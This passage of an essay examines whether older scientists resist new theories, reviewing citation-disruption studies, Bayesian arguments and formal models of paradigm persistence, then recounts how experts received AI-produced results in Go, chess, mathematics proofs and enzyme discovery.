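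Lin and colleagues then divided 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years into four groups by β. The chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 5 per cent declined with career age in every group, but it was higher throughout for those who moved most, whom they call generalists. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to write such a paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists were also less attached to the literature of their student days and published fewer papers a year.

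This suggests that long service in one field matters more than age, which agrees with the star study, where most of the newcomers were established scientists from other subfields. But the result depends on the same disputed index, and two of the authors also worked on the *Science* paper. Another possible explanation is that when a physicist writes a paper for biologists, the biologists may cite it without citing the physics behind it, because they don't know the physics. That raises the paper's disruption score even if no biologist has given up an idea.

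Lin and colleagues found that teams of generalists scored higher than teams of specialists even when their papers cited the same number of fields, so citing more widely does not account for the difference. This is only a partial answer, because two papers that each cite three fields can still have very different readers. Generalists also wrote more papers alone, and might have scored higher for that reason.

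We also don't know whether moving to a new field keeps people inventive. Inventive people may be more willing to move, or more able to find a post in a new field. The working paper has the same problem. It found that scientists cited newer work if they had changed institution, taken up new topics or worked with younger colleagues, but people choose to do these things.

### Less disruptive work is not resistance

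Even a perfect measure of disruption would be little help in determining whether older scientists reject other people's theories. A geologist who accepted plate tectonics in 1967 and spent the next twenty years using it to explain the Appalachians would be evidence against Planck's principle. But that geologist would have a low disruption score, because anyone who cited this work would also cite the theory's founders.

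Einstein is a good counterexample to Cui and colleagues' argument, although they use him to illustrate it. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) quotes their description of him as having "transitioned from disruptor to gatekeeper" when quantum mechanics came along. His best-known attack on the theory is a 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, published when he was 56. They argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and physicists now regard the paper as the beginning of the study of quantum entanglement. Park and colleagues list it among the important papers that cite no earlier work, so its disruption score under the formula is 1, the highest possible. "Gatekeeper" is also a poor description, since Einstein nominated Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger, two founders of quantum mechanics, for the Nobel Prize.

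Evans goes further in Steimer's article, saying that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The evidence for active fighting comes from the working paper, in which a computer program sorted 236 million citations by purpose, based on the wording around them. Cui, Wu and Evans treated citations labelled "compare or contrast" as critical. The share of papers with at least one such citation rose by about 15 per cent over thirty years of a career. Older scientists also disproportionately directed their critical citations at younger ones.

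The finding on critical citations is the most relevant in this body of work because it concerns how scientists respond to other people's ideas. It is also fragile, because the category may include sentences that compare two measurements without attacking either. The program put 8 per cent of all citations in this category, and 43 per cent of papers contained at least one, which seems too many for real hostility. The working paper is also inconsistent. The main text says that criticism increases with career age, but the description of the regression that accounts for field and team size calls the relationship negative. This may be a writing error, but it is important to clear up.

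For the later study, Cui and colleagues used a better definition of criticism. An annotator read 20,000 sentences and marked those that challenged or questioned the cited work, or took a different view of it. The definition also includes sentences that merely acknowledge a study's limitations. Senior scientists checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 89 per cent. Whether that is a good result depends on how rare criticism was in the sample. If it made up 8 per cent of the sentences, someone who marked every sentence as uncritical would have been right 92 per cent of the time.

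Even if older scientists do criticise younger ones more often, they may be right to. Most surprising claims are wrong, and the people who exposed N-rays and cold fusion would also appear in these data as critics of new work. Testing whether age makes scientists resist correct theories would require checking which of the claims criticised in these citations later held up. A small version of this study looks feasible, since 20,000 labelled sentences are already available.

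In their working paper, Cui, Wu and Evans found that research topics turned over more slowly in fields with more scientists past their twentieth career year. A rise in the share of older scientists predicted slower turnover in the next year or two better than the reverse, but they don't claim that this shows cause. A year or two is very short for a demographic effect, and students choosing a subject may notice that a field is going stale, and avoid it, well before its keywords show the change.

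Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya's *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, the biomedical study mentioned earlier, tracks words rather than citations, so Larrègue and Gingras's objections to the disruption index do not apply to it. Its finding that young first authors with experienced last authors are the quickest to try new ideas is hard to reconcile with the view that laboratory heads hold their juniors back. But laboratory heads may still push their juniors towards older references, because a paper can use a new technique and also cite a decades-old paper that the head favours.

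## Models of why a community keeps a wrong theory

Counts, deaths and citation records show what scientists did, but rarely why. In a formal model, the modeller assumes a rule for how scientists learn, choose their work or judge one another, and calculates whether a community that follows the rule ends up with the right theory. Although a model can't show that real scientists follow its rule, it can show that a community may keep a wrong theory for decades even if nobody in it is foolish or dishonest, and which circumstances make that likely. The simplest arguments concern one scientist deciding alone.

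### Whether retraining pays

In the investment argument, a scientist gives up work while learning a new theory in return for doing better work in the years that remain. Suppose retraining takes two years' output and then raises annual output by 10 per cent. Making up the lost work takes another twenty years, so retraining increases total output only for someone with more than twenty-two years left. A scientist with thirty years left would gain 0.8 of a year's work by retraining, while one with fifteen would lose 0.7, so they may choose differently even if they agree about whether the theory is true.

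If the new theory has an even chance of being wrong, and retraining is worthless if it is, the expected gain halves and the break-even point moves to forty-two years, which is longer than most careers. On these figures, no established scientist of any age should retrain. Students are the exception, because they have to learn some theory anyway and learning the new one takes them little extra effort.

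Messeri argued that job security works in the opposite direction to investment, so the investment argument doesn't simply predict that older scientists will be slower to accept a new theory. This fits the order he found among earth scientists, where senior people accepted the theory first and younger ones overtook them once it was respectable.

A professor who decides not to retrain has no reason to oppose the theory unless its success would make the professor's existing skills less valuable. If it would, a professor who sits on a hiring committee has both the motive and the means for gatekeeping.

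### When it is reasonable to reject a correct theory

Suppose a new theory is so surprising that only one in 1,000 like it turns out to be true, and someone reports evidence that is 50 times more likely to appear if the theory is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, this multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 50, from 1:999 to 50:999. The probability is then 50/1,049, or about 5 per cent. Historians will write about the cases in which scientists wrongly rejected a theory, but a scientist who rejects theories this surprising on such evidence will be right about 19 times in 20.

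The same arithmetic limits how long the rejection stays reasonable. A second independent result of the same strength raises the probability to 71 per cent, and a third raises it to over 99 per cent. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 and still rejects the theory after three such results needs a reason to think the results share a flaw. The two sides are often arguing about whether such a flaw exists. If a faulty method would give the same result one time in ten when the theory is false, the result can favour the theory by at most 10 to 1, however striking it looks, and repeating the experiment with the same method may add almost nothing.

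Two scientists can also read the same paper correctly and disagree. If the evidence favours a theory by 50 to 1, someone who initially gave it a 1 in 10 chance should now be about 85 per cent confident, while someone who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance should still reject it. Longwell's "exceptional severity" towards continental drift was therefore as reasonable as his initial estimate. Such estimates come from experience of how similar ideas have fared, not from Bayes' theorem, and people with different experience, such as geologists who had worked in South Africa, can reasonably start with different ones.

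A theory with a 5 per cent probability of being true is still worth testing if the test takes a month and the theory would transform the field. The low calculated probability is a reason to excuse people who withheld belief from Semmelweis in 1847, but not the officials who stopped a commission from investigating his claims.

### Polanyi's defence of scientific authority

In most sciences, a newcomer's theory has to overcome the prior beliefs of a whole profession. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a chemist who later became a philosopher, defended this arrangement although he had suffered from it.

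In 1914 Polanyi proposed a theory of adsorption, the way gases collect on the surface of a solid. He thought the solid attracts gas molecules from some distance, so they pile up in a thick, compressed layer. Irving Langmuir, an American chemist, soon offered a rival theory in which atoms at the surface hold a single layer of molecules. Physicists had by then concluded that forces between atoms are electrical, and the electrical forces they knew of should not have reached past the first layer. Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin before an audience that included Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, and failed to persuade them. In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that neutral molecules attract one another in the way Polanyi's theory required. Few chemists took notice until after the Second World War. Chemists now use both theories, for different materials.

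Polanyi told the story in *Science* in 1963 and concluded that such mistakes are unavoidable in a system that is still worth having. Jones's *Orthodoxy and Dissent* reprints the central passage, in which Polanyi attacks Bertrand Russell for claiming that science triumphed by replacing authority with observation. Polanyi answered that "the authority of current scientific opinion is indispensable", and that scientific method must work within an orthodoxy that allows only limited dissent. Nobody can examine every claim on its merits, so journals and universities have to dismiss most implausible ones quickly. But he also called the dangers of authority "an unceasing menace to scientific progress" and asked scientists to admit that dissenters run grave risks.

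Polanyi's defence of scientific authority carries some weight because he had every reason to complain about it. It fits the early years of his own case well, when his critics had a specific physical objection. It fits the later years much less well, because London removed the objection in 1930 and the neglect continued. By his own account, Polanyi did not teach the theory to his students in Manchester, because outside examiners would mark them on the accepted one. Authority can save a profession from wasting its time only if somebody reopens a case when the grounds for dismissing it have gone, and Polanyi doesn't explain who will do that. Models of whole communities are mostly about this problem.

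### Deaths that make persuasion possible

Martins (2009), in *Social Effects in Science*, simulated a community that learns partly from experiments and partly from its own members' opinions. It has 1,024 members on a grid, each with four neighbours, and they choose between two theories, A and B. A is better, but nobody knows it. Each member keeps a score

*ν* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the member gives to A. A positive score means favouring A. Whenever a member sees a neighbour favour A, the score rises by a fixed step, and whenever a neighbour favours B, it falls by the same step. Some members also do experiments. Each time one of these updates, there is a probability *ρ* that he or she consults an experiment instead of a neighbour. Experiments always favour A.

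If nobody dies, B survives in pockets. Neighbours who agree keep raising one another's confidence, so a member in the middle of a pocket may end up dozens of steps away from changing sides. When a tenth or a quarter of the members did experiments, some holdouts always remained, however much weight the experimenters gave to their own results.

Martins then let members die at random and replaced each with a newcomer who held a weak opinion. Only 1 per cent of the community favoured A at the start, and newcomers took sides in proportion to current opinion, so nearly all the early ones began on the wrong side. A could still take over the community if experimenters relied on their own results enough. An experimenter with one neighbour who favours A and three who favour B feels an average push towards A of

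*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − 3)/4 = (3*ρ* − 1)/2

which is positive only when *ρ* is above one third. Below that value the better theory never spread, and in several runs its few supporters gave it up.

Martins takes this as support for the idea that retirement and death help new theories, but the mechanism differs from Planck's. Planck's new generation grows up familiar with the new truth, whereas 99 in 100 of Martins's first newcomers grow up with the old error. These newcomers help because they hold the error weakly, so experiments can still change their minds. Replacement alone would not help. In runs without experiments, high death rates could still bring the community to a consensus, but that consensus could just as easily be on the wrong theory.

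Older scientists in Martins's model are stubborn because of an error in reasoning. Members of the community treat a neighbour's unchanged opinion as new evidence each time they see it, so someone who has worked beside the same colleague for thirty years becomes nearly certain by counting one opinion many times. Martins also assumes that experiments never mislead, and he warns against using the model for quantitative predictions.

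### Biased promotion and weak tests

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), the economists Akerlof and Michaillat took Planck more literally by modeling scientists who never change paradigms. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm. For each student, one tenured scientist picked at random decides whether to grant tenure. Those who get tenure train students in turn, and the others leave.

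One paradigm is better, so its followers do better research on average, but luck and skill also affect quality. An unbiased judge would therefore deny tenure to some followers of the better paradigm and to a larger share of the followers of the worse one. The second share is the field's "power", a term from statistics for the chance that a test catches a false hypothesis. Judges are also slightly biased towards their own side. If *σ* is the share of tenured scientists who follow the better paradigm, it changes at the rate

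*λσ*(1 − *σ*)*J*

where *λ* is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains students, and *J* is the better side's chance of tenure minus the worse side's.

Without bias, *J* is always positive and the better paradigm always wins, though slowly if power is low. This agrees with the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that a lack of experiments delays the removal of bad theories but doesn't prevent it. With bias, *J* can turn negative. In the invented example below, an unbiased judge would reject 50 per cent of the better side's candidates, and bias shifts each judge's decisions by a tenth.

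| Better side's share of judges | Power | Better side's chance of tenure | Worse side's chance of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| 30% | 55% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 10% | 60% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

In the first row the better side's candidates do better work and still fare worse, because nine judges in ten belong to the other side. The better paradigm then shrinks until it disappears. It survives only if its share starts above

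*σ*\* = ½ [1 − *d* / ((1 − *d*)*ε*)]

where *d* is power minus the share of the better side that an unbiased judge rejects, and *ε* is the bias. With *d* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.1, the threshold is about 24 per cent. Once *d* exceeds *ε*/(1 + *ε*), or about 9 percentage points here, there is no threshold, and the better paradigm wins from any starting share above zero. A small improvement in the tests can therefore reverse the outcome, as the last row shows.

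All change in this model comes from replacement, as in Planck's remark, but retirements do not favor the correct theory. Both sides retire equally fast, so the retirement rate drops out of the equation. If a field trained more students to make up for more retirements, it would change faster but in the same direction, and a correct minority below the threshold would die out sooner.

Akerlof and Michaillat compare the survival of a worse paradigm with experiments on flour beetles in the 1950s and 1960s. Entomologists put two species in a jar and expected the fitter one to win every time, but sometimes the other survived. The beetles ate eggs, and preferred those of the other species, so the more numerous species could win even if it was less fit. The better paradigm can still lose even if a committee decides on tenure, if its supporters are the more biased side, or if they train more students.

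Power depends on what tests exist and on whether anyone uses them to decide who gets promoted. Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the first condition with two examples. Few astronomers accepted that the Earth moves around the Sun until Galileo saw the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter through his telescope. In 1887 Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued that an economy could produce more than buyers were able and willing to pay for. Economists dismissed the idea as absurd until the Great Depression.

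Medicine illustrates the second condition. In Paris in the 1830s Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days with those bled later, and found a death rate 76 per cent higher in the first group. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett of Edinburgh reported no deaths among 105 patients he treated without bleeding, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was routine. A leading textbook still recommended local bleeding for robust patients in 1909. Radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, made up 86 per cent of American breast cancer operations in 1968, seven years after George Crile published figures showing that it saved no more lives than milder surgery. A large trial confirmed this in 1981. Evidence against the standard treatment was available in both cases, but young surgeons advanced their careers by performing the standard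 operation well.

These histories fit the model but don't test it. Akerlof and Michaillat chose them, and did not look for fields with weak tests that corrected themselves anyway. The model also predicts change that is too slow. If each tenured scientist puts forward a candidate every ten years, the better paradigm needs about 44 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, even with perfect tests and no bias. Once good tests existed, geologists accepted continental drift much faster than that because they changed their minds.

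### Fields that still have good problems

Some delays involve no wrong theory at all. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010), in *Research Cycles*, modelled how researchers divide their time between adding to existing fields and opening new ones. In a 2006 draft by Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, each researcher writes papers in one period and enjoys the resulting reputation in the next. A paper in an existing field is worth

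*ω* − *β* ln(*n*ₜ / *n̄*) + *θ* ln(*n*ₜ₊₁ / *n*ₜ)

to its author. Here *ω* is the field's promise, *n*ₜ the number of papers in it so far, and *n̄* the number a new field starts with. The second term makes each further paper worth less as a field fills up. The third is a reward for citations, which is larger if many people write in the field afterwards. Opening a new field takes more time per paper, and nobody knows its promise in advance.

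When researchers open many fields in one period, they leave plenty of good follow-up problems for the next. If an hour spent opening fields attracts more than an hour of follow-up work, the community eventually stops opening fields and works only on those it has. Returns then fall until trying something new is worthwhile again. In one simulation, phases without new fields lasted one or two periods and phases with new fields lasted one to six, in no regular order. A larger reward for citations led researchers to open more fields and made such cycles less likely. A large enough reward could also produce fads, in which people open new fields because they expect others to cite them.

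Bramoullé and Saint-Paul describe the published model as a rigorous foundation for Kuhn's theory, which is somewhat overstated. To keep the mathematics manageable, the draft assumes that all earlier fields become unusable one period after new ones open, so it assumes the clean break of a revolution rather than deriving it. Researchers in the model never oppose anything, and they do no research when old. The model is still a useful warning that a field that keeps an established approach may look stubborn from outside when its members are still finding good problems there.

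### Agreeing too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman worried about the opposite failure, in which scientists are too easily persuaded to abandon a correct theory. His 2010 model uses a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

The scientists in Zollman's model choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method looks better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. It is hard to tell which method is better, because the better one yields on average one extra success per 1,000 attempts, while luck alone typically moves the total by about 16.

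In Zollman's model, groups in which everyone saw everyone's results were the least likely to settle on the better method. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two others, were the most likely to. In the fully connected groups, a run of unlucky early results with the better method could lead everyone to abandon it at once, and then no new results appeared to correct the mistake. Zollman took his example from the usual account of ulcer research, which historians have since questioned, but the model's result doesn't depend on that account.

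Stubbornness can provide the same protection as poor communication. A scientist's initial opinion in this model works like a record of imaginary past trials. Someone who starts with 2 imaginary successes in 4 trials will estimate a success rate of 52 per cent after seeing 520 real successes in 1,000. Someone who starts with 3,000 in 6,000 will move only to 50.3 per cent. When Zollman gave his scientists very strong initial opinions, the fully connected groups went from worst to best, because some members kept working on the better method through a run of bad luck, and everyone eventually saw enough results to agree. Stubborn scientists arranged in a ring did badly, often failing to agree within 10,000 rounds. A community therefore benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough to prevent hasty decisions but eventually ends, which Zollman calls "transient diversity".

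*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this idea to many other models. It lists behavioural inertia, in effect the habit of sticking with what one is doing, among the mechanisms that help groups in this way, along with noisy communication and sparse networks. However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's advantage for poorly connected groups disappears under other assumptions about group size and the success rates of the theories. If one method is clearly better, people will find it anyway, and limiting their communication only wastes time.

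### When stubbornness helps

Stubbornness helps a community find the truth in Zollman's model but hinders it in the models of Martins and of Akerlof and Michaillat. This difference comes from several of the models' assumptions, but not from weak tests, since Zollman's tests are about as weak as tests can be.

In Zollman's model, scientists get evidence about a method only by using it, so an abandoned method produces no evidence in its favour. In Martins's model, experiments favour the better theory whatever the experimenter believes, so the community loses nothing if everyone gives up on A for a while. Real sciences vary in this respect. Astronomers who believed that the Earth stood still could see the phases of Venus through a telescope, but a laboratory that has dropped a line of research will not find the result that would have vindicated it.

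In Zollman's model, stubbornness can protect scientists from misleading early results. It has no such benefit in Martins's model, where experiments are always right and the sooner everyone believes them the better.

The models also differ in which side the stubborn scientists start on. Zollman assigns strong opinions at random, so about half of the stubborn scientists start out favouring the better method. In the other two models, nearly everyone starts out favouring the wrong theory, as one would expect when the correct one is new. Stubbornness keeps a correct theory alive when its few supporters are stubborn, but delays its acceptance when the majority who favour the wrong theory are.

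Whether stubbornness helps or harms a community probably depends most on how much power stubborn scientists have over others. In Zollman's model they can only carry on with their own work, whereas in Akerlof and Michaillat's they decide who gets a job. Du Toit kept collecting evidence for drift when most Americans had dismissed it, which helped geology. Jeffreys's refusal to accept drift after 1966 did little harm, since nobody needed his permission to study it. Klein's refusal in Vienna did much more harm, because he could also end Semmelweis's appointment. A community that wants the benefits of stubbornness without the harm would let people pursue unpopular theories for a long time, but give them little say over who else gets posts and money.

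Even a few holdouts can be a problem when a community needs to act. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, point out that the mechanisms that keep scientists diverse can do harm by preventing swift agreement on a theory that works. A few unconvinced obstetricians in 1850, unlike a few unconvinced geologists, could have killed their patients.

### What anyone has tested

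None of the four models comes with a statistical test on real scientific communities. Akerlof and Michaillat offer four case histories, and Zollman's 2010 paper offers one, the ulcer case. Martins relies on calculations and simulations, as do Bramoullé and Saint-Paul. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 review of the field, Zollman says that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested, partly because nobody can rearrange the contacts of thousands of people.

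Laboratory experiments have tested some of the assumptions. In one common design, people take turns to guess whether a bag holds more red or blue marbles. Each sees a few marbles privately and hears the earlier guesses. If the first two people say "red", a third who has drawn mostly blue may sensibly say "red" too, and later guessers then learn nothing from that guess. Even rational groups can therefore settle on the wrong colour, and real groups do make poor use of their information, much as the theory predicts. Some subjects ignore the others and announce what they drew, which helps the people after them. Martins's threshold depends on this behaviour. Another experiment that Zollman reviews found that people don't discount repeated opinions enough, which is the same error that makes the scientists in Martins's model stubborn.

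Evidence that limited communication helps is less consistent. Zollman cites several experiments in which groups searched for the best solution to a puzzle, and concludes that sharing less sometimes helped by keeping their attempts more varied. But in one of these experiments, by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in 2012, the better-connected groups did better over 256 trials with groups of 16, even on a problem designed to favour poor connections. These experiments also varied who could see whose results rather than how stubborn the subjects were, and the subjects had no careers invested in their answers.

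The claim about weak tests looks the easiest to check against real science. A researcher could choose fields in which a new instrument suddenly made testing much easier, and record who got posts and which theory they held for twenty years before and after. If Akerlof and Michaillat's model is right, followers of the better theory were less likely than their rivals to get posts before the instrument arrived and more likely afterwards. Tracking scientists who already had posts would show how much of the change came from conversion, which the model leaves out.

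## How people have received unfamiliar results from AI so far

Since 2016, experts have had to judge results from AI systems, including some that no human had thought of. They have adopted these results fastest where checking is easiest, as in board games. Adoption has been slower in mathematics and slower still in laboratory science.

Someone may decline to accept a result because it is wrong, because nobody has checked it, because they can't understand it, or because they dislike its source. Unfamiliar results mostly meet resistance for the second and third reasons. They look less likely to be true, so a sensible reader wants more checking, and they are harder to follow. Planck's complaint applies only if people keep refusing to accept a result after someone has checked it and they have had a fair chance to understand it.

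### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. Lee said afterwards that he had begun to doubt the moves he knew. Other players could soon practise with programs of similar strength.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured what professional Go players did next. They analyzed 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They compared the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move chosen by KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. A move scores 97 if it leaves the player's chance 3 percentage points lower than KataGo's choice would.

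The average quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The analysis accounts for lasting differences between players, so the arrival of more talented newcomers can't explain the rise. Established players improved within a few years at most, which makes this a case of conversion.

After 2016, players also left known sequences sooner, and their new moves got better. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the records. The table shows average move quality in percentage points, compared with ordinary moves before the strong programs arrived.

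| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Departing from tradition used to cost a player about 0.6 points, and afterwards it cost about 0.1.

The players seem to have learned something general about Go, rather than only memorising the program's moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games no longer match any recorded sequence by move 21.

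The study has two weaknesses. It scored play using KataGo, one of the programs the players learned from, so a player who learned to favor the same moves as KataGo would score better even when those moves were mistakes. KataGo plays so well that this is probably a small problem. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs.

In "How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?", Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 moves by professional Go players and found that younger players improved more with AI, though this does not mean that older players refused to learn. The finding agrees with counts of scientists in which younger people were quicker to accept a theory once it had become respectable.

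Go offers nearly ideal conditions for a new idea to be accepted. A professional who doubts a move can have a program play it out in minutes, and players who adopt good moves win more games. There is also no committee through which an eminent player who dislikes a move could stop others from using it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A chess experiment was a harder test, because its designers chose ideas that human players lacked. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program's internal activity for patterns associated with its plans. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and that a second program could learn from. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern. A journal version of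 the paper appeared in 2025.

Four top grandmasters each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and puzzle totals.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
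| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The participants' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance would rarely produce such a gain, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group that attempted it without the lessons in between. The participants included Vladimir Kramnik, born in 1975, and Dommaraju Gukesh, born in 2006. Schut and colleagues did not link scores to names, so the results can't show whether age mattered.

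The grandmasters did not seem to mind that the ideas were strange. One plan advanced a pawn near AlphaZero's own king, which one grandmaster called "not natural". The same grandmaster went from zero to two correct out of four on the idea behind that plan.

The grandmasters showed some sign of old habits, though. In the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking, and suggest that players may have fallen back on familiar strategies even after learning the new one. In another case, a grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because the opponent's rook could then defend an extra pawn. AlphaZero calculated that the rook would be badly placed there. The grandmaster had given a specific reason and was wrong, much as Kirchhoff was about Planck's dissertation.

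### Mathematics with and without machine checking

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but checking a long one may take specialists months or years. Some recent AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from the previous ones.

People had reason to be wary of AI claims in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians rejected the claim because it was wrong. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, refuted it by explaining that "open" on the site meant that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

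The next large claim, a much stronger one, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof that it can, with a written paper and a Lean version. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

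Some people accepted the AI proof immediately. On the same day, the respected science magazine Quanta ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By comparison, specialists needed about three years to agree that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, was complete. That was the only Millennium problem solved before this one. The recent proof probably got credit so much faster because it had a Lean version.

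But Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem is true, but someone who studied the paper to learn why may have read an argument that no computer had checked.

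The loudest dispute was over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had been working on related equations. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The proof could be correct even if their complaint is entirely justified.

### Seven hundred papers at once

On the same day as Hansen's report, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they cover 372 groups of results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

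OpenAI began correcting the papers almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

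These 17 papers are about 2 per cent of the total. That figure includes only the mistakes that someone found in the first days, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version.

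None of these reports includes a count of how many of the other 705 papers an outside mathematician has read in full, so there is no basis for treating them as accepted. The amount of work is enough to explain any lack of outside checking. If 42 per cent of the 372 groups have a Lean version, about 216 do not. One specialist would need 18 years to check those, at a month each. Many specialists could share the work, but they would have to put aside their own research.

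The papers are hard to understand, which makes this worse. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the solution unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI rubbish. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had seen were better at citing other people's work. These complaints are about bad writing, which mathematicians would also hold against a human author, so they are not evidence that the ideas were too new.

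Bauerschmidt added that he would probably have deleted these papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. By his account, OpenAI's name got the papers a better hearing than their contents alone would have. Lord Rayleigh's name did the same for his paper in Barber's story.

Other mathematicians objected to the papers because of their source. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It objected to the company's conduct, which is a separate question from whether the theorems are true. At the other extreme, Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era in mathematics.

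Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use every day, has a sound basis. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the proof, so it would be unfair to call them resistant for withholding judgement.

### The enzyme that two groups found

Biologists can't settle a claim by running a program. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, announcing the first results from its new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

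Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a large database of DNA for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent flagged a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The company said its scientists gave only high-level direction.

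Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, since they do not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, found them "genuinely intriguing". Biologists are therefore waiting for experiments before they accept or reject the larger claim that this could be a new way to edit genes.

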